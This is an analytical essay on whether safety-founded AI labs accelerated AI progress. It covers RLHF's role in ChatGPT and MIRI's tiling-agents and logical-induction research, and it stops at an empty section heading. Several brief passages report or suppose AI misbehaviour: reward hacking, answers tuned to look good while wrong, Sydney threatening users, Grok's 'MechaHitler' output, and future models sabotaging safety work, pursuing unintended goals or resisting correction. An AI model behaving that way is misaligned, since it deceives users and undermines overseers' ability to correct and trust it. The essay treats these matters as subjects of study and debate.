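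OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. They had good reason to worry about Google, which owned DeepMind, the leading lab, and had far more money and computing power. But they overestimated how close DeepMind was to creating what Musk called a "deep mind." In February 2016 he put the chance of this happening within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." American planners had taken a similar attitude to Soviet missiles. Unlike Germany in 1942, DeepMind really was trying to build what its rivals feared. But around 2019 it underestimated how much larger models and more computing power alone would improve AI, and it fell behind for a while.

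In an email of 2 January 2016, Hassabis warned Musk that OpenAI could backfire, arguing that giving AI technology away would not solve the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world" (Internal Tech Emails, *Steve Jobs and hiring*, 2026). Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but his argument was reasonable. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that it would make sense to share less as AI became more powerful. OpenAI did start to share less, initially withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. By then, though, the company was contributing to the race in ways that had little to do with open publication.

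### Anthropic and its investors

Dario Amodei led much of the work on GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to make its models bigger as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe. Hassabis had hoped to use a lead in the same way.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. R&D World quotes his explanation that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision." He had not objected to selling AI products, but he wanted safety built into the models from the start.

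Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI safety. Tallinn had earlier held about 1% of DeepMind through his investment fund, according to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The following year Anthropic, which had about 40 employees, raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a prominent effective altruist, led that round.

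In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why it was building AI. It said that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that competition could push companies or governments to deploy systems they couldn't trust. Anthropic believed that researchers could work on many of the most serious problems only with access to the most capable models. It acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since building those models for safety research could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

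Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he and other worried investors had refused, ordinary venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start. He uses his returns to pay for safety work. But he admits that he can't be sure whether such investments do more good than harm. Besides providing money, early investors' support can also persuade people to work at a company.

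### How the companies could speed up AI

Musk now thinks that founding OpenAI sped up the AI race. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's power. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he also described Anthropic's split from OpenAI as a consequence he had not foreseen. Founders rarely admit such things, but Musk isn't a neutral judge. Two months before the interview, he had lost a lawsuit against OpenAI because he had sued too late. He also owns a competitor, xAI, which he incorporated in March 2023, the same month he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI.

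A new competitor raises the price of talent. OpenAI had offered its first researchers $175,000 a year, but Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the day after its launch. Facebook had already made one of those researchers a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year, so OpenAI did not begin the competition for researchers, though it may have intensified it.

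OpenAI also made it normal to spend enormous sums on general AI. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. By 2017 its leaders had concluded they would need billions, and they began planning a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk agreed that this was the next step but left after failing to get control. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in 2023.

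Rivals learned from successful products what was possible and what customers would pay for. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3. Google's research head, Jeff Dean, wanted to combine the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders resisted until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In Hao's account, Chinese companies and investors also began to spend heavily on such models only after ChatGPT.

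Anthropic's part in ChatGPT's release resembles the earlier races against rivals who were not racing. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. But *Book review* says OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. If that's right, Anthropic's existence sped up the race even while the company was holding back. Mallaby writes that after ChatGPT's success "the incentives for gradualism crumbled," and Hassabis described the situation to him as "wartime" five months later.

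The new companies also made it much harder for anyone to slow down near the end. A lab with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still finish first, but a lab with a two-month lead can't. Kokotajlo thinks OpenAI's founding ruined Hassabis's plan in this way. The plan was already fragile because Facebook had its own research group and Google had a second one, Google Brain, which published its most important discoveries for everyone to use. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his reviewer is unconvinced.

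### The case for building AI

Altman's claim that someone else would have built advanced AI is the oldest defence of these companies, and good evidence supports it. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, so it was hardly the only company able to push AI forward.

But even if someone else would have built it, they might have done so several years later, and that delay could matter a great deal. Believing this argument can also help make it true. If two founders each build because the other probably will, both build, though either might have stayed out if the other had. This objection doesn't defeat the whole argument, because Google had its resources before OpenAI existed. It applies better to Anthropic, whose main rival was a company its founders had helped to build.

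Anthropic's second defence is that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable of their time. It argues that large models behave differently from small ones, that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. And if advanced AI proves very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from advanced systems.

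These are good reasons for studying large models, but they don't show that a safety lab must be first to build them. Researchers a year behind the frontier would miss the newest behaviour but still have a great deal to study. When Anthropic announced its second round of funding, it listed reverse engineering the behaviour of small language models among its achievements. How far behind a lab can be and still do useful safety research probably depends on the problem and on how fast the frontier is moving. A year's gap matters more now than it did in 2021 because the frontier is moving faster.

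The third defence is that a careful company at the frontier can influence rivals and governments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would need as its models became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits such policies with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws could remain in force even if Anthropic becomes less careful. It's unclear how much of this influence required Anthropic to build frontier models. Lawmakers might have listened to an independent research group, but it couldn't have shown that a company could follow the rules and still compete.

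### Anthropic's record at the frontier

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models became dangerous faster than the company could make them safe, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced a third version without that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). An executive said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

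Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also provides for public risk reports, outside reviewers and a roadmap of safety work, and it recommends measures for the whole industry. Anthropic revised it three more times by the end of May. Outsiders may learn more under this policy than before. But Anthropic was supposed to make its rivals more careful, and their pace instead led it to loosen the policy's most demanding promise.

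Critics also accuse Anthropic of joining the race it had promised to avoid. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes an author's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In 2023, Anthropic published a weaker commitment, saying it would generally not publish capabilities research and would be thoughtful about demonstrating capabilities. At the time, a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* already worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were "nontrivially accelerating AI hype and progress" by competing with each other.

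Anthropic, previously second-best, now leads the other AI companies. At his trial in 2026, Musk ranked it first, ahead of OpenAI and Google, and in November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. This lead gives Anthropic the access to frontier models that its founders wanted, but it also means that rivals are now trying to catch up with Anthropic.

Anthropic, which was founded partly out of fear of rapid AI progress, now expects its own research to speed that progress up. On 10 November it disclosed that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had judged that its newest model, Claude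 Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

By then many people inside the labs wanted to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Hassabis has also asked for a US government standards body to oversee frontier labs.

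*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, so its probability is not fixed.

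Anthropic also acted alone when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November. The pause counts against critics who took the February change to mean that Anthropic would never hold back while rivals continued. But a company can keep training a model and use it for its own research without releasing it, so if the main worry is AI speeding up AI research, a pause in general release addresses only part of it.

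These calls are some of the best evidence that having worried people in charge of frontier labs is useful. A lab leader who asks for limits is harder to dismiss as ignorant or afraid of the technology, but easier to accuse of self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. If governments slow the race, Anthropic's influence will look much more valuable than it does now.

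### How much sooner AI arrived

Some of the discoveries behind today's AI came from these companies, and others would have existed without them.

| Advance | Date | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, which showed how well large neural networks could recognise images | 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, before OpenAI existed |
| Training one network quickly on hundreds of chips | By 2017 | Many groups, including Facebook |
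| The transformer, the design behind modern language models | 2017 | Google Brain |
| Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, data and computing power | 2019–20 | OpenAI, including several future founders of Anthropic |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI, in a team led by future founders of Anthropic |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | OpenAI |

The transformer, which made the later language models possible, came from Google Brain, which was not founded for safety. OpenAI's main contribution was to bet that a much larger transformer would be much more useful, and then to prove it publicly. RLHF, the training method that uses people's ratings, also helped turn the models into a product.

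We can estimate the acceleration from how far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend. It was about ten times the size of any earlier language model of its type, so training it on the same amount of text would take roughly ten times as much computation. According to Anthropic, the computation used for the largest AI models had been growing tenfold each year. If that growth had continued without OpenAI, another company would have trained something similar about a year later. But OpenAI and DeepMind were responsible for part of the trend, so the delay could have been longer.

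Google's behaviour suggests that a product like ChatGPT could have taken much longer to appear without OpenAI. Google invented the transformer in 2017, but its leaders did not commit fully to giant language models until ChatGPT frightened them more than five years later. They had the researchers and the chips, so they mainly lacked the conviction that it was worth doing. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years. A ten-year delay is harder to believe, because chips kept getting cheaper and more companies could have afforded the experiment each year.

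AI companies founded to make AI safe plausibly brought ChatGPT forward by about one to five years. They probably brought the most advanced AI of 2026 forward by less, perhaps six months to three years, because companies that started later would have had better chips and could have caught up faster. These estimates are judgements from a handful of events, and someone who thinks Google was about to change its mind in 2021 could reasonably give lower ones.

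The three companies bear unequal responsibility for speeding up AI. OpenAI probably accounts for most of the acceleration up to 2022. DeepMind contributed partly by frightening OpenAI's founders into action. Anthropic's founders may have sped up AI more while at OpenAI, through GPT-3 and the scaling laws, than Anthropic did in its first two years. Anthropic has since become one of the leaders, and its effect on the pace has probably grown.

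Bringing AI forward backfires only if it leaves the world in more danger, and that depends partly on how much the companies improved safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived 20 years after OpenAI's founding, and the companies brought it forward by three. Safety researchers would then have 17 years, and would need to get about 18% more done each year to be equally prepared. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived after 12 years, they would have nine, and would need to get a third more done each year.

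Access to frontier models could plausibly have made safety research that much more productive. But governments also need time to write laws, test them and negotiate with other countries, and access to a better model speeds up that work much less.

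## Alignment research that made AI products better

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Customers want that too, so the same work can make AI both safer and easier to sell. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Safety researchers developed it because they feared that powerful AI would pursue badly chosen goals. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which drew heavy investment into AI. Critics argue that this left less time to make powerful AI safe.

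### How RLHF works

Programmers often train an AI agent with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well. If the formula is only roughly right, the agent may learn to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this difficulty to a larger worry that advanced AI systems would have different goals from people.

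They replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two clips of behaviour have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. The agent then trained on scores from the reward model, which could rate far more behaviour than any person had time to watch. After about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula.

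Paul Christiano, who began this work at OpenAI, expected from the start that simple RLHF would run into trouble when AI systems did work that people couldn't judge. He wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, for example by debating each other before a human judge. But he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

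### InstructGPT

A language model like GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because that is how many web pages go on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions instead, and named the result InstructGPT. They trained it in three steps:

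1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version from the first step, so that it would not drift towards odd text that happened to fool the reward model.

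Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from an untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The first and third steps of InstructGPT's training together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

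InstructGPT was less impressive as a safety measure. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. They had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so the model mostly became better at doing what its user asked.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of tasks their customers brought, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They also considered this good news for safety. Companies may refuse to use a method with a high "alignment tax", meaning that they must give up money or performance to use it. RLHF had a low alignment tax. But a method that companies adopt because it improves their products will also attract customers and investors.

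### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The most detailed account of what happened next is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let GPT models browse the internet. The project's leader, John Schulman, argued that it was partly alignment work, because a model that could look things up might be more honest. Several safety researchers joined. One member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the browser, which had been unreliable.

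By the end of 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had chatbots that had grown out of alignment projects. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on tuning language models with RLHF, moved to DeepMind and led the development of the chatbot Sparrow. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described training a general assistant as a way to study alignment.

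### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable, and that simpler methods such as supervised tuning worked nearly as well. He expected safety research to account for little of the progress in AI capabilities, because safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed things up. He also thought the field needed experience with RLHF, because researchers can learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and because it is hard to interest anyone in RLHF's subtle failures if nobody has tried it. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

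The claim about supervised tuning is the easiest to check. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised tuning, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Supervised tuning was therefore a large improvement on plain GPT-3, but RLHF added another clear one. Ngo cites a stronger result against Christiano, that the small InstructGPT beat a supervised model a hundred times its size, but this is a misreading, because the larger model was plain GPT-3. Christiano could also point to comparisons between a later OpenAI model with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, which he thought showed a real but modest difference.

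Average ratings may understate what RLHF was worth to a company, because a few terrible answers can make a product fail. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, in its search engine Bing, and it insulted and threatened some users. Critics of Christiano treated the release as a natural experiment, since Sydney had apparently been trained without RLHF. But they were relying partly on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and Sydney also read web pages, which gave users another way to elicit such responses.

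### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented under Christiano's post that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of that effect. Christiano found this implausible. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant, anyone could easily try it, and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020.

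Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, general AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI and had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

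Both men wrote before most of the investment arrived, so their estimates may be low. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some of that spending would have happened without ChatGPT, which would itself have had some success without RLHF. Even so, an estimate of a few days is hard to believe unless other companies were about to do the same thing.

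### How soon others would have acted

The safety researchers' effect on when powerful AI arrives depends on how much longer a good chatbot would have taken without them, and on how much faster AI improves once one exists. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate. The figures below are invented.

| Wait for a similar chatbot | Extra AI progress once it exists | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
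| 3 months | 5% | 5 days |
| 1 year | 5% | 18 days |
| 1 year | 15% | 8 weeks |
| 3 years | 15% | 5 months |

Christiano's guess of a few days fits the top row, while Habryka's estimate of two to four months requires a longer wait or a larger effect. To justify a longer wait, Habryka said that Anthropic was the only other lab that had built a system for RLHF, but this leaves out DeepMind's Sparrow. Still, Irving had led Sparrow and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so all three efforts depended on a few people who knew each other and had similar worries. Ngo similarly argues that, across the whole field, many of the people who would supposedly have done the work anyway were other safety researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it.

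*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, gives another reason to expect a longer wait. It argues that before ChatGPT, few researchers were working at the cutting edge and they were under little commercial pressure, so a useful idea could go unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Google's long hesitation over chatbots is also evidence against Christiano's view. A wait of one to two years seems more likely than three months, although a company could have released a cruder chatbot with supervised tuning alone.

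Conjecture also argued that early progress is especially dangerous because AI improves exponentially, so a small push now has large effects later. This is only partly right. If capabilities double every year and someone finds a trick that improves them by 10%, every later milestone arrives about seven weeks sooner, however long the growth continues, even though the gap in capabilities keeps widening. An early push has a growing effect on the date only if it also raises the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors. ChatGPT did attract them, so Conjecture's conclusion may still hold in this case.

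Christiano, by contrast, expected to regain some of the lost time later. He argued that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. AI researchers call this kind of gap between what AI can do and what people realise it can do an overhang. Conjecture replied that closing an overhang means discovering sooner what AI can do, which is hard to distinguish from speeding up AI progress. Sam Marks, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and defends most of Christiano's reasoning, agrees that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

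### Solving the problems that companies can see

Even if RLHF brought AI forward by only a few months, that time might have mattered for problems that RLHF doesn't address. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) makes this argument about safety research in general. Some problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and politicians can understand them and are unlikely to allow a system's release until they seem solved. Other problems are "illegible", meaning obscure or easy to overlook, and leaders may release a system without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

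Suppose a company will release a powerful AI system once it has fixed the visible problems, which will take four years, but the hidden problems need five. If safety researchers help the company fix the visible problems a year early, the system comes out after three years of work on the hidden problems instead of four. Wei Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, because that gives leaders a reason to wait. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists examples, including whether AI systems will be good at philosophy, which could matter a great deal if people rely on AI advice about what is right.

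The argument assumes that leaders wait for visible problems to be fixed before they release a system, and one commenter on the post doubted that they do. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If companies release systems despite visible problems, then fixing those problems speeds up release less than Wei Dai fears, and it still protects people from them. But RLHF suits the argument better than most safety research, because it fixed faults that made a chatbot hard to sell.

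Wei Dai also anticipates Christiano's answer that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can make progress on a hidden one. This answer is strong if RLHF led to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check. Otherwise, the time was lost and the hidden problem remains unsolved.

In an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described two other ways that alignment research could do harm. A new method might excite people so much that they neglect another approach that would have worked. Or it might work well enough to give them "a false sense of security". RLHF can do the latter because it rewards answers that look good to people, which can include wrong answers. Christiano replies that companies without RLHF would have covered up the same faults with cruder tricks, and that annoying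 faults rarely lead anyone to find a deep solution. That is probably true of companies, but less obviously true of researchers choosing what to study.

Safety methods that are burdensome to use have the reverse problem. The 2026 paper *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that, without regulation, only cautious labs will adopt new safeguards, and that this will slow them down and let reckless labs take the lead. RLHF avoided this because every lab wanted it. Laws that required the burdensome methods would remove this disadvantage for cautious labs, but methods that are easy to adopt could still speed up the whole industry.

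### Pessimization

Ngo focuses on how the term "alignment research" broadened, more than on RLHF itself. OpenAI's safety team struggled to get early language models to follow instructions, and Irving remembered the group deciding to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei pushed for larger models, arguing in part that good alignment research needed them. Anthropic then built a general assistant to have something to align. More recently it has worked on automating alignment research, which also teaches models to do other kinds of AI research. Each step had a safety argument behind it, but in Ngo's view the term eventually covered work that a company interested only in capabilities would have done anyway.

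He calls this pessimization, the tendency of some people to produce the opposite of their stated goals. He blames arguments about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check and which people with money and prestige at stake can easily distort. He includes himself, and admits that status was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he claims that a community that keeps reasoning this way shouldn't be trusted with power.

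Ngo is persuasive about the incentives, but a researcher with selfish motives can still be right about the effects. In the discussion of his essay, a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of the AI labs, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF at the time. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers had anticipated and measured how the method would break down if pushed too far. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight.

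Working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety reasons became harder to defend as its commercial value became clear. In 2017 the method was used to train simulated robots, and few people expected it to make money. By March 2022, OpenAI researchers had found that RLHF improved a language model more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. From then on, anyone who worked on RLHF for safety reasons had to count its commercial effect as one of the main results.

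### Counting the safety gains

Marks's main objection is that Ngo counts the harms of alignment research and assumes the benefits are close to zero. Marks, who says he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, argues that AI could be in a worse state. Today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks that are hard to score, such as investigating another model's behaviour. He credits much of this to the decision to build AI from language models. Marks has a stake in the question, and it is hard to know how much of the good behaviour came from safety research and how much from luck.

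In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Marks also defends a longer-term plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people make the next one safe. The plan requires each generation to be good at safety research and not to sabotage it or seize power. Marks thinks safety work has already improved today's models in many of these respects. Ngo replies that developers have no reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. Another commenter notes that Anthropic's plan for automated alignment researchers covers only fairly simple tasks. Those are probably visible problems in Wei Dai's sense, so success with them would not refute his argument.

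Better evidence would come from failures that nobody had trained against. Researchers could hide a flaw in a model, or give it a task whose answer they know but its supervisors don't, and see whether methods derived from RLHF help the supervisors catch the mistake. If the methods did so reliably, even as models became more capable, the original plan would have worked, and a few months of acceleration would seem a modest drawback. If the methods worked only on faults that customers complain about, RLHF would look much more like an intervention that made outcomes worse.

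Christiano concedes that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. The argument against his work that he finds most convincing is that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better with small models. The benefit again depends on how long they would have had to wait. Google's and Facebook's internal plans from 2020 to 2022 would help to estimate the wait. If either company was preparing to release a chatbot of similar quality in 2023, the world lost very little time because of RLHF research.

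## Research agendas built for a different kind of AI

RLHF suited the AI of its day so well that it helped companies sell their models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had nearly the opposite problem, because much of its mathematics suited a kind of AI that nobody has built. MIRI began studying how to make advanced AI safe when few AI researchers took the question seriously. Its warning that advanced AI could pursue goals people did not intend has held up much better than its research plans.

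### The AI that MIRI expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, when he still wanted to speed up AI. By MIRI's account, he realised within about three years that giving human values to an AI smarter than people would be a problem in itself, and most of MIRI's research turned to it. An AI that is very good at achieving its goals could be disastrous if those goals are slightly wrong, because it would also be good at getting round anyone who tried to correct it.

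That argument does not depend on how people build the AI, but plans for making it safe do. A critic commenting on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy recalls that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a program that would then improve itself repeatedly, and that he mocked neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. The summary is hostile, but it helps explain the research that followed. If a few programmers were going to write an AI's goals and rules of reasoning by hand, they would need exact definitions of both.

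MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014, when neural networks were already doing well. AlexNet was two years old, and Google had just bought DeepMind. MIRI's researchers thought their work would matter anyway, because they were not trying to design a particular system. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then ran MIRI, calls their aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He cites a story by Yudkowsky about people who want to reach the Moon but need to discover calculus and Newton's laws before they can usefully argue about rockets.

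### How an AI could trust its successor

One problem on the agenda was how an AI should reason about a successor as capable as itself. Suppose an AI runs a power grid and takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action won't cause a blackout. It is considering handing over to a faster program that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The first AI can't check each of its successor's future actions, because the upgrade is meant to handle situations the first AI hasn't foreseen. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe.

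Because the two programs share their axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed why it can't. Write T for the axioms and Prov(P) for the claim that T can prove a statement P. For any T that includes ordinary arithmetic:

if T proves "Prov(P) → P", then T proves P

So a system that could prove that all its own proofs are sound could prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. A consistent AI therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve a still weaker one, and after enough upgrades the axioms would be too weak for the AI to run the grid. MIRI's researchers called this the tiling agents problem because they wanted a design that could repeat like tiles on a floor.

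People trust colleagues and successors without a proof, and the researchers wanted to know what would justify similar trust in a machine. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem, but he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the best-known result of this period. It concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Before anyone calculates a very distant digit of pi, it seems sensible to assign a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory can't easily explain why, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including that digit.

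Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, and treated the prices as probabilities. Prices are reasonable if no trader with a practical amount of computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If the market kept pricing 7s at 20%, for example, a trader could keep making money by selling those bets. The researchers found a procedure that produces reasonable prices, though it is far too slow to use. They also proved that a reasoner whose probabilities meet this standard learns to trust its own future beliefs, which is a small step towards trusting a successor.

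### The search for an alternative to neural networks

In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive soon and added a second line of research. They wanted to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters a little at a time to reduce errors. Soares argued that networks trained this way would be too opaque to make safe, even if researchers greatly improved their reliability. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use birth control. Gradient descent might similarly select an AI for one goal and produce one that pursues a different one.

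By this time MIRI knew which kind of AI was winning and was betting that it could invent something better, so it was no longer simply guessing wrong about the future. Soares did not expect the new methods to be as fast or efficient as existing ones, so companies might have ignored them even if they worked, because of the high alignment tax.

In 2018 MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default. Soares was unsure whether good ideas about alignment would also make AI more capable. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives upper and lower bounds for the answer to a calculation. That makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so sharing such ideas would be harmless. Or they might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent machine learning. He also reported that researchers had avoided whole areas of thought in case an idea turned out to be dangerous,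 and thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project to find new foundations, begun in 2017, "has, at this point, largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Some of the staff left, and other researchers at MIRI continued with the older mathematical questions. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year.

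### From research to a global halt

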